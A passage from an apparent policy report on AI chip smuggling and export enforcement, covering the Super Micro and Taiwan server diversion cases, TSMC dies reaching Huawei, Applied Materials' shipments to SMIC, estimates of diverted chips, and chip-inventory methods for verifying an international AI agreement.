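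CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* adds details from the court papers. The seller was probably the server builder Super Micro, which prosecutors did not charge, and the chipmaker was probably Nvidia. A purchase order from late December 2023 covered 232 servers worth about $61.8 million, apparently as part of the deal first discussed in October. When the chipmaker's employees voiced suspicions, the seller put this order on hold and refunded the money.

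An anonymous informant also emailed the Commerce Department screenshots of the men's messages in early 2024. The published accounts do not show whether this happened before or after the seller became suspicious. Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its "due diligence process works well". That fairly describes the result, since the men received no chips. But the seller had already accepted a large payment when its doubts arose, and the same American was able to approach it again in April 2024. He signed another certificate, this time for 500 servers for a second Thai company, but that deal also failed. Authorities made no arrests until March 2026, and the complaints contain only accusations.

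If the allegations are true, the certificates did nothing to stop the orders, because someone who plans to divert servers will also sign a false statement. Prosecutors can still use the signature as evidence. Vetting worked because two companies tried to confirm the buyer's story with someone other than the man who had signed the certificate.

### Billions of dollars of servers for one customer

The largest case involves a single customer in Southeast Asia. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, along with a general manager in the company's Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that the customer bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024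 and 2025 and posed as the end user for the real buyers in China.

The $2.5 billion is what the customer bought. Prosecutors have not said how much of that reached China in total, but they say at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. At about $266,000 a server, the price in the Thai purchase order, that would be roughly 1,900 servers in three weeks, or fewer if they held newer, more expensive chips.

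Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the customer and, as its purchases grew, held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and the Taiwan manager allegedly worked to get the holds lifted and to weaken the audits, and the customer used false records to show it had enough data-center space. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says the men deceived it too.

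The company audited the customer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department did its own check in December. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and the defendants presented falsified hardware with falsified serial numbers instead. Security cameras recorded some of the preparations for the December check. The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first made investigators suspicious, or whether the officials who came in December believed the hardware was genuine.

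Liaw pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027, and the Taiwan manager remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw's trial was scheduled for November 2, 2026, but in mid-November Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the prosecutors' allegations as not established in court. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or did.

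Vetting failed here even though the compliance staff had the right suspicion, because people senior enough to override them allegedly wanted the sales to continue. In the Thai case, the chipmaker had made its own inquiries, so the sale did not depend on the seller's judgment alone.

The audits came too late and relied on what the auditors could see. Even an audit that exposed everything in August would have come three months after the shipments in April and May. A serial number connects a machine to a sales record only if the number is still on the right machine. To verify the servers reliably, an auditor has to switch on a sample and check the chips inside, or use electronic location checks that do not depend on labels.

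### Taiwan's 130 servers

Taiwanese prosecutors brought a separate case in August 2026 over servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. They charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, and that another 56 never left Taiwan.

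According to prosecutors, Nvidia's sales rules require staff to visit any customer that buys more than eight high-end AI servers. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a Taiwanese news report from November 2026, describes one such visit on September 10, 2025, when Super Micro and Nvidia sent people to the buyer's rented data-center space. The space could not support 130 such servers, and prosecutors claim that the Nvidia manager knew this, hid it from his company's reviewers, and urged Nvidia to speed up the deal before the review was finished.

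The reviewers should have asked whether the buyer had enough power and cooling to run 130 servers, a check similar to the test of the missing parts in the dispute over Iraq's tubes. If each server holds eight chips, as is usual, the order contained 1,040 chips and would draw well over a megawatt. A buyer without that capacity probably means to use the servers somewhere else or resell them. Reviewers can make this check without knowing the buyer's intentions, but someone has to measure the capacity rather than accept a document about it.

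The last 56 servers stayed in Taiwan because officials found false information in the application for an export permit. The sellers wanted to ship the servers to Japan, and customs officials required a permit for strategic high-technology goods. Unlike the manager who had released the servers, the permit officials had no stake in completing the sale. Coast guard investigators working on smuggling had also found suspicious export declarations, and prosecutors made the first searches in May 2026.

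The charges are breach of trust and forgery. UDN reports eight defendants rather than nine. The court held preparatory hearings in October and November. At the second hearing, a project manager from the data-center company denied committing any crime. He compared his employer to a landlord and said that customers commonly move their servers. If he is right, an auditor who finds that servers have left a building has reason to ask where they are but cannot assume they were smuggled. Super Micro told the Associated Press that its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrests of its former employees.

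The table compares how the controls performed in the three cases, assuming that the prosecutors' accounts are accurate.

| Control | Thai orders, 2023–2024 | Southeast Asian customer, 2024–2025 | Taiwanese buyer, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of the buyer | Worked; the chipmaker could not confirm the end user | Raised doubts, but insiders undermined the review | Failed; a manager misled the reviewers |
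| End-user certificates and similar statements | False, and no obstacle on their own | False, but accepted | False information helped the sale; officials caught it in the permit application |
| Site audits | None needed, as no servers left | Met falsified hardware in August and December 2025 | A visit before the sale missed the lack of capacity |
| Serial numbers | Not tested | Falsified | No public evidence |
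| Other sources | Anonymous tip | Security cameras | Export permit and coast guard inquiry |

### When the servers cross another border

Investigators can also lose track of a shipment because each government sees only part of its route. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading a supplier about who would use its servers. An anonymous tip had started the investigation, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, but Singapore's law minister said he did not know whether they had stayed there. He needed American help to get the suppliers' records and Malaysian help to learn about any onward shipment.

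Singapore's wider investigation includes Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based there. American officials checked on servers at Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore's government says it first learned of their interest in the company on the day of the check, four months after its police had begun investigating. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that the police found too little evidence against a former director but are still investigating the company.

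In November 2026 the United States moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List of buyers that need extra licenses and will probably not get them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his government had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming" (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). Singapore also complained of "limited cooperation" from Super Micro. The company disputes this and says it has responded to every request (The Straits Times, *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*).

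Sales records can show the wrong country for chips even when nobody has lied, because companies often pay from a regional office and have the goods delivered elsewhere. Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, but a senior official there said that chips shipped to the country accounted for less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. An analyst trying to locate the chips therefore needs delivery records as well as invoices.

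### Why a large order looks ordinary

An order for 232 AI servers does not stand out the way an order for 20 tons of Grade 350 maraging steel does. The purchase order in the Thai case listed a model that CRN could match to a product on Super Micro's public website, so the seller could not infer the customer's plans from the specification.

The price doesn't do much to set the order apart either. Spending $170 million on vacuum pumps would be remarkable, but AI companies regularly spend far more than that. Super Micro helped build a cluster of over 100,000 H100s for Elon Musk's company xAI. At eight chips per server, that is at least 12,500 servers, nearly 17 times the 750 in the Thai order. Broadcom, which makes AI chips called TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power. The 600 servers with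 controlled chips in the Thai order would have held about 4,800 chips, equal to 0.6 percent of Broadcom's shipments that quarter.

Rapid growth is also a poor warning sign in this market. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a new cloud company that doubles its orders within a year may just be keeping up with its competitors. When Super Micro's compliance staff questioned a customer's growing purchases, a salesperson could have truthfully cited many examples of similar growth.

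Warning signs can flag many more honest orders than diverted ones. Suppose a server maker receives 1,000 large orders a year, ten of which are for diversion. Its compliance staff use warning signs that catch eight of those ten but also flag 5 percent of the honest orders. They will flag about 58 orders, and only eight of them, or roughly one in seven, will be real cases. The other 50 will come from legitimate customers, who may buy elsewhere if the company makes them wait. A sales department will want to clear the flagged orders quickly, and for most of them that will be the right decision.

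The staff can improve these odds by looking at the customer rather than the goods. In one Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips he had bought from a supplier in North Carolina. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that Hsu's company was a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million had come from companies and people with ties to China. The supplier could have asked how such a small firm planned to use the chips, but it may not have known where the money came from, and a bank that saw the transfers might not have known what they paid for. Investigators seized part of the hardware and, according to the prosecutor, kept about $100 million worth from leaving the country.

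### How many chips reached China

Criminal cases cover only the diversion that somebody has noticed, so researchers have tried to estimate the total. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first of the estimates below in October 2023. CNAS (2023) forecast how many chips smugglers could obtain if they tried, based on possible routes through other countries, how much enforcement officials could manage, and how carefully large exporters checked their customers. The researchers had no count of chips that had already arrived.

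By June 2025 more evidence was available. CNAS (2025) used press reports, sellers' advertisements and other evidence to estimate how many chips smugglers had moved during 2024. Its probabilistic model combined uncertain figures into a range of possible totals. Among advertisements that mentioned the seller's stock, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. Together the advertisements implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two sellers may advertise the same chips.

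Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and gives its total in H100-equivalents rather than numbers of chips. It draws on indictments and investigative reporting about diverted or missing chips, and on evidence from the resale market.

| Estimate | Period | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | Forecast for each year | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips | None given |
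| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 660,000 |

The forecast was probably too low. The median for 2024 is well above "tens of thousands", although the bottom of the 2025 range is still compatible with it. One possible reason is the alleged sales to the Southeast Asian customer. At the Thai price, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,400 servers with 75,000 chips. If most of those chips went to China, this customer alone may have supplied about as many in two years as the forecast expected from all smugglers together.

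The later median, 660,000, covers several years and gives more weight to newer chips than the earlier median, 140,000, which covers one year. Smuggling may well have increased in 2025, as the shipments alleged for that spring suggest, but comparing the two medians does not give the size of any increase.

Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in known or alleged cases, about the same as its low estimate. That estimate therefore implies that almost all diversion has been reported, which is hard to believe when several cases began with anonymous tips. But the alleged cases are not proven, and some reports may count the same chips twice. The high estimate depends much more on indirect evidence from the resale market.

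At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total computing power, which implies about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal purchases and domestic production. If that 1.3 million figure is correct, the smuggled share could be anywhere from about 18 to 55 percent across the range of estimates. Dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC are another irregular source of chips for China.

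Trade statistics provide a partial check on these estimates. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Comparing both countries' records can therefore be informative, even though the product codes do not separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The gap could also have innocent causes, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third country. At the Thai price, $3.2 billion would buy about 12,000 servers with 96,000 chips, a substantial part of the total but well below even the low estimate for all routes.

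These estimates are far too imprecise for a treaty inspector who had to account for China's chips. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high figures is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters the size of the one Super Micro helped build for xAI.

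## Chip fabrication: dies made for Huawei and machines sold to Chinese factories

An inspector who cannot find every finished chip could start at the few plants that make them. Two American investigations suggest how much chipmakers and their suppliers know about their customers. One concerns dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei. The other concerns machines that the American toolmaker Applied Materials sent to Chinese chip factories through South Korea.

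### The companies that AI chips depend on

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few suppliers there are. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic, the dies that do the computing. No other company offers the advanced packaging that joins those dies to their memory at a scale comparable to TSMC's. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

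With so few plants, inspectors could follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could stop production altogether. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that export controls can make such monitoring easier by keeping AI computing in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part.

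Inspectors could also check one company's figures against another's. If each processor contains two dies and a packaging plant reports 100,000 finished processors, the plant should have used 200,000 dies. If the foundry delivered 260,000, someone has to account for the other 60,000, which may be defective, in storage or in another country. The check is weaker when one company both makes and packages the dies, as TSMC often does, but inspectors could still compare its figures with those of the separate company that supplies the memory.

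All this depends on the companies' governments cooperating. It also leaves out chips that a country makes in its own factories, an omission that matters most for China.

### What China makes for itself

China's leading foundry is SMIC, which is partly state-owned. It offers manufacturing processes down to 7 nanometers. (These figures are labels for generations of technology, and smaller ones are newer.)

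The available figures for 2026 are Huawei's targets, and actual output may have been quite different. According to Particle News' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, which summarizes Bloomberg reporting, Huawei aimed to double its output of the Ascend 910C, its leading AI processor, to about 600,000. It projected up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend series. Each 910C contains two dies, so 600,000 of them would need 1.2 million dies.

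Even an exact count of Huawei's processors would not show how much China can make, because some contain foreign parts. In 2025 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's 910C processors and found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Both Korean companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after American export controls in 2020.

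Huawei may have been using memory it had stockpiled. TrendForce cites a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, whose sources said Huawei believed it had enough for a year of production. CSIS suggested Huawei might have bought much of it from Samsung, possibly through shell companies, before the United States restricted such memory in December 2024.

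An inspector therefore cannot infer SMIC's production from Huawei's sales. If Huawei sells 600,000 processors in a year, SMIC may have made all 1.2 million dies or only some of them, depending on how many Huawei had already obtained from TSMC.

### How a teardown exposed the dies

American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Processors Were Made by TSMC* (October 2024) reported, citing unnamed people, that TechInsights had found a TSMC die in one of Huawei's best AI processors. Heise's *Surprise* explains that TechInsights bought a Huawei accelerator card, the Atlas 300T A2, and ground down its processor to examine the silicon. The processor was an Ascend 910B, the model before the 910C.

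Two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters said the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (The Japan Times, 2025). TSMC stopped the shipments and began an internal investigation. Sophgo said it had given TSMC evidence that it "has nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to Heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

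Members of the US Congress do not accept the denial. In an August 2026 letter to the export-control bureau BIS, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), called Sophgo a front company for Huawei. He wrote that TSMC had produced about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and that Sophgo had ordered them as if for its own products and diverted them to Huawei. His dollar figure is a private estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

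There are two main estimates of the number of dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million and that Huawei had all of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies to this design. His figure is for production, so it could be higher partly because some of the dies were defective or never reached Huawei.

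The estimates of 2 to 3 million dies fit the order's reported value of $500 million. If a wafer cost $10,000, that would buy 50,000 wafers, each yielding 40 to 60 dies, which is plausible for a large processor die. Each 910C uses two dies, so Huawei had enough for 1 to 1.5 million processors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* gives about a million, roughly what Huawei needed for a year.

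According to Moolenaar, Huawei obtained the dies in 2023 and 2024, so TechInsights found one only after TSMC had delivered a large number. The discovery depended on Huawei selling the card. If Huawei had kept all the processors in its own data centers, or supplied them only to the Chinese military, outside researchers could not have bought one.

### What the foundry's checks missed

A foundry should be better than a server seller at recognizing a suspicious order, because it receives the chip's complete design. According to Taiwan News, Heim pointed out that the Sophgo dies were designed for AI, which should have been a warning sign.

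Still, a foundry cannot tell everything about a chip from its design. Moolenaar writes that a Chinese company or its front could lie to TSMC about a chip's specifications and end user. A finished processor's performance also depends partly on how fast its circuits run and how many dies share a package, and the customer may decide both later. Two dies that are each below a control limit could exceed it when combined in one package.

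TSMC might also have discovered the connection to Huawei by comparing Sophgo's design with the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei. Published photographs show many similarities between that chip and the 910B. However, foundries promise to keep customers' designs secret, so they may be reluctant to search one customer's files to check another.

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with a rule for foundries and for the companies that package and test chips, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its stated purpose was to protect national security and help these companies comply with controls on advanced chips. Foundries now had to presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a newer one was a restricted AI chip, unless they had specific reasons to conclude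 otherwise.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes how a foundry could overcome this presumption. A designer that BIS had approved or authorized could attest that the chip's performance was below the limits. Or a foundry that packaged the chip outside China and certain other countries could attest that the finished product had few enough transistors. The foundry can estimate the transistor count from the chip itself, without trusting the customer.

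Senator Elizabeth Warren explained in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the foundry rule did not itself require licenses. It relied on a license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Moolenaar believed that TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule anyway, but they were relying on their own reading of an unclear law.

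Under a rule that BIS issued in November 2026, a foundry needs a license to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

Such a broad presumption affects many ordinary products. Companies use the 16- and 14-nanometer processes, which are about ten years old, to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held back several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked compliance. TSMC has not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

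Approving designers in advance reduces the number of doubtful orders, but it makes the approved companies more attractive as intermediaries. CSIS warned that such a company might place orders for Huawei for a profit. It also thought Huawei could try the same thing with Samsung or Intel. The foundry would see an approved name and a plausible design, and might again learn only from a teardown that the dies were for Huawei.

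### What a die reveals about where it came from

Physical examination can identify the foundry because each one builds its transistors, wiring and memory cells in its own way. TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis* uses the original Ascend 910 to show what the firm can determine from a die. Its engineers identify the manufacturing process, wiring layers and memory cell types, and estimate the die's manufacturing cost. They traced the Ascend 910 to a particular TSMC process. A smuggler can print a new name on the package or falsify a serial number, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did, but cannot change how the foundry built the circuits.

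The layout of a chip is a less reliable guide to which foundry made it. Before the TechInsights discovery, *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware) compared photographs of the 910 and the 910B and described the second as a product of SMIC. The 910B had fewer cores, the units that do the calculations, and differed in other ways. But those differences showed only that Huawei had changed the design, and either foundry could have made the new one. The article may have been right about some 910Bs, because Huawei could have bought dies from both companies.

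A teardown shows who made the dies in one processor, so researchers need several teardowns to draw conclusions about the rest. If half of all 910Cs contained SMIC dies, five chosen at random would all contain only TSMC dies about 3 percent of the time. But researchers rarely get a random selection, because they examine the processors they can buy, which may all come from the same early batch.

Engineers also cannot tell from the silicon who ordered a die or how it reached Huawei. To find out, investigators needed to know which TSMC customer had ordered a matching design. The date of manufacture can also be hard to determine, because two dies of the same design can look identical even if the foundry made them a year apart. After the 910C teardown, TSMC said the die was the same one that TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, and not "a more recently manufactured die", according to Notebookcheck.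 If so, Huawei was using up its old supply and had not found a new way to buy from TSMC. But TSMC had an interest in this explanation because it faced a possible American penalty of $1 billion or more, and an inspector would want to see its production records.

### Fifty-four machines sent through Korea

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, machines that shoot charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. SMIC had been a customer since SMIC's founding in 2000. On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied Materials that it needed a license to send SMIC certain equipment, because the equipment might benefit the Chinese military. In December, BIS put SMIC and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which extended the license requirement to everything covered by American export rules.

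According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), the company then applied for licenses but worried that SMIC would not wait. A managing director wrote in January 2021 that competitors were "knocking on their door" and offering to deliver immediately. Implanters for SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, and the company thought losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year.

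Applied Materials had already been planning a way to keep selling. Workers at its factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, built part of each machine. The company then shipped the unfinished modules to its Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them. Workers in Korea finished and tested the machines and sent them to SMIC. The company's trade-compliance staff believed this work turned the machines into foreign products that no longer needed an American license.

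BIS rejected this reasoning. The company's staff had asked whether the work in Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment, a test from customs law that does not appear in the export rules. Because production had begun in the United States and almost all the parts came from there, the machines still counted as American. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees released them by hand once a checklist based on the wrong test was complete.

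Between March 2021 and June 2022, Applied Materials sent SMIC the controlled equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. Two further attempted shipments, worth $7.8 million, brought the total to $126 million. The penalty was $252 million, twice that total and the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The company admitted the conduct and agreed to two audits. The managers and compliance employees responsible no longer work there.

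It is unclear how strongly the penalty will deter others. It equals about two years of implanter sales to SMIC, but only about 1 percent of the company's 2022 revenue. It also came almost four years after the last shipment, and BIS did not order SMIC to return the machines.

Unlike the sellers in the server cases, Applied Materials knew who the real buyer was. It started building each machine only after SMIC had ordered it, and it knew which subsidiary would receive it. Export controls failed to keep the machines out of China, but a treaty inspector with access to the company's files could have listed all of them.

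An analyst without those files might have wrongly concluded that SMIC had lost its supplier. The last direct shipment from Gloucester to SMIC without a license was on September 21, 2020, and American trade statistics would then have recorded deliveries to South Korea. The license applications were more informative, because they showed the American government that SMIC still wanted the equipment.

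### Following a machine after the sale

Chipmaking machines are easier to follow than chips, mainly because there are far fewer of them. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion. The controlled equipment for the 54 implanters cost about $118 million, or $2.2 million per implanter. At the price in the Thai case, that money would have bought about 3,500 AI chips. An inspector could more easily find 54 machines that fill part of a factory than 3,500 chips that fit in a few dozen racks.

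The machines also have few possible buyers, since hardly anyone except a chip manufacturer or a research laboratory needs an ion implanter. Applied Materials claimed that its technology was in every chip factory in the world and that this gave it "broad insight" into the industry. A few toolmakers could therefore give inspectors a nearly complete list of the factories that use foreign equipment.

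Installation creates more records. An implanter arrived at SMIC in several boxes from Korea and had to be assembled with an enclosure and a loading unit shipped separately from Singapore. Once a machine is connected to a factory's power, gas and automation systems, the owner cannot easily move it. It then needs maintenance, spare parts and software, often from the original maker. Every service visit confirms where the machine is and whether it still works.

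These advantages depend on a continuing relationship between a machine's maker and its owner, which export controls can end. IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export Control on Chipmaking Tools* describes a campaign in Congress to restrict both the sale and maintenance of such machines in China. Without maintenance, Chinese factories would probably produce fewer chips. But foreign technicians would also stop visiting, and the factories would have more reason to train their own staff and find other parts suppliers.

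Used machines are also hard to track. Before 2021, the Korean subsidiary of Applied Materials mainly refurbished old implanters for various customers. If a factory sells a machine to a dealer, the maker may not know where it is until the new owner asks for help. Spare parts are even harder to track, since a new power supply may be for a repair or an additional machine. Within six months, Applied Materials set up a line in Korea that turned unfinished modules and parts into complete equipment. Few others could do this as quickly, because they would lack its designs and testing equipment, but an inspector who counts only complete machines at the border could miss such a project.

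Chinese factories already have many older machines. Most of the equipment that SMIC bought from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 did not need an export license, and many of the machines are still running. To find them, the parties to an agreement would have to rely on Applied Materials' sales records or on inspections. Some older models remain important for advanced production. In a spring 2026 letter about deliveries from the Netherlands to advanced Chinese factories, Moolenaar named two ASML lithography machines that are less advanced than the company's EUV models. He wanted the United States to control the shipments even if the Dutch government did not.

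Purchases from China's own toolmakers weaken tracking the most. The Chinese government has told chipmakers to use domestic machines for half of their new capacity, according to a January 2026 Tom's Hardware article reposted on SoylentNews. If they comply, foreign toolmakers' records would cover only about half of any expansion. This resembles Iran's switch from maraging steel to carbon fiber, except that China is replacing the foreign supplier rather than the technology.

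### China's attempts to build an EUV machine

EUV lithography is the hardest technology for China to replace. The United States does not allow EUV machines containing American technology to go to China, even to factories owned by TSMC or Samsung. The SoylentNews article cites reports that China was secretly trying to copy the technology and had assembled a "Frankenstein" machine, which had not yet produced a chip.

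A prototype is an important step, but a factory needs machines that can print many wafers with very few defects. ASML's customers already had such machines, while China had not yet made a chip with its prototype. The reports are also secondhand, and a government hiding the project may have got further than outsiders know.

If China succeeds in building its own EUV machines, inspectors would lose their simplest check on the most advanced chips. Today they could ask ASML where all its EUV machines are, and any factory without one would be severely limited in the chips it could make. With a Chinese manufacturer, inspectors would also need access to its workshops, or would have to look for the chip factories directly.

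### Could a state hide a chip factory?

Koopmanschap and Barten believe that a secret factory could not make frontier AI chips today or in the next few years, because it would have to be too large and complex. They do not calculate how many machines or engineers such a factory would need, but the trade in chipmaking equipment gives their view some support.

A chip factory is hard to build on a small scale. Suppose a state wants 100,000 working dies a year, but its process is so poor that it gets only 20 from each wafer. It would need 5,000 wafers a year, or about 100 a week, which is very little for a commercial factory. But it would still need lithography machines, implanters and many other kinds of equipment, and engineers who could make them all work together. SMIC told Applied Materials that implanters alone were holding up the expansion of its northern Chinese subsidiary. A centrifuge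 program has no such minimum, and Kemp thinks nearly any state could build simple centrifuges without imports.

Most countries therefore could not realistically build a secret factory for advanced chips. They would have to import almost every machine from a small group of companies, hire foreign specialists, and then find high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

China is the main exception because it has experienced engineers, its own toolmakers and many foreign machines. It also may not need EUV. SMIC offers a 7-nanometer process even though China cannot buy EUV machines, and the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo were of the same generation. Inspectors who watched only EUV machines could therefore miss a factory that produces chips like the 910B. But China would have to equip this second factory without alerting foreign suppliers or hurting SMIC's own expansion. That seems unlikely while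 Chinese factories depend on foreign equipment, but it will become easier as domestic machines improve.

Smaller or older factories could also matter more if developers learn to build dangerous AI systems with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that small clusters of chips would then be a worse problem for inspectors, because a cluster capable of breaking the agreement would be smaller and harder to find than a factory.

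A state has easier ways to obtain undeclared chips than building a secret factory, such as storing dies before an agreement begins. If Sophgo ordered 50,000 wafers, and wafers ship 25 to a box, they would have fit in 2,000 boxes, or a few shipping containers.

Another is to take chips from a factory that inspectors already know about. Every factory discards some defective dies, and only its staff know exactly how many. If a factory made 1.6 million working dies in a year, as Huawei hoped its suppliers would in 2026, and falsely reported 5 percent of them as scrap, it could hide 80,000 dies, enough for 40,000 910Cs. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the number of wafers that enter the factory with the test results, and examine some of the supposed scrap themselves.

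## Counting AI chips and locating them after sale

A chip can drop out of the records at the factory, where staff may write off a good die as scrap, or at any later point on its way to a data center. Inspectors can look for missing chips by comparing totals, which may show that 40,000 chips have disappeared but not which ones. They can also record every chip and check where each one is. This identifies missing chips, but only those that someone recorded, so an agreement would probably need both methods.

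### A balance sheet for chips

Comparing totals works much like a warehouse stock check. Inspectors take the number of chips that existed on a certain date, add those made since, and subtract those that owners have declared or scrapped. For a single country, they also add imports and subtract exports.

For example, a country might start the year with 1 million AI chips and gain 300,000. If its owners declare 1.24 million at the end of the year and report scrapping 20,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. They could be in a secret cluster, but they could also be in a warehouse or on a truck, or someone may have miscounted.

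No public body keeps such a balance for the whole world, but Epoch AI has estimated most of the numbers needed for one. The table shows the figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's work.

| Group of chips | Number | Share of production |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
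| Other owners, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

The last two rows add up to the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not trace to a particular company. Most of these chips are probably not hidden, since the "other" group includes many smaller companies that Epoch AI does not follow individually. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

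That limit is weaker than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten don't calculate how many of the 4.5 million chips further work would trace, so "about a million" is a guess. The limit also holds only if the companies that own the other 15.7 million chips would declare all of them. A government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from a well-known company under its control, and those chips would not be in the remainder.

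Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips, so "traced" is a loose description of what it did. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that its researchers start from estimates of total sales, then divide the chips among the major owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates, capital spending and their own study of large data centers. This gives an approximate number for each company, but it can't be used to find a particular chip.

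Small errors matter a great deal because the remainder is the difference between large numbers. If the estimate of total production is 5 percent too low, another million chips exist that nobody is looking for. To notice 10,000 missing chips, inspectors would have to know the worldwide total to within 0.05 percent. Estimates from financial reports cannot be that accurate, though factory records might be. The sales data behind the estimates also cover only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

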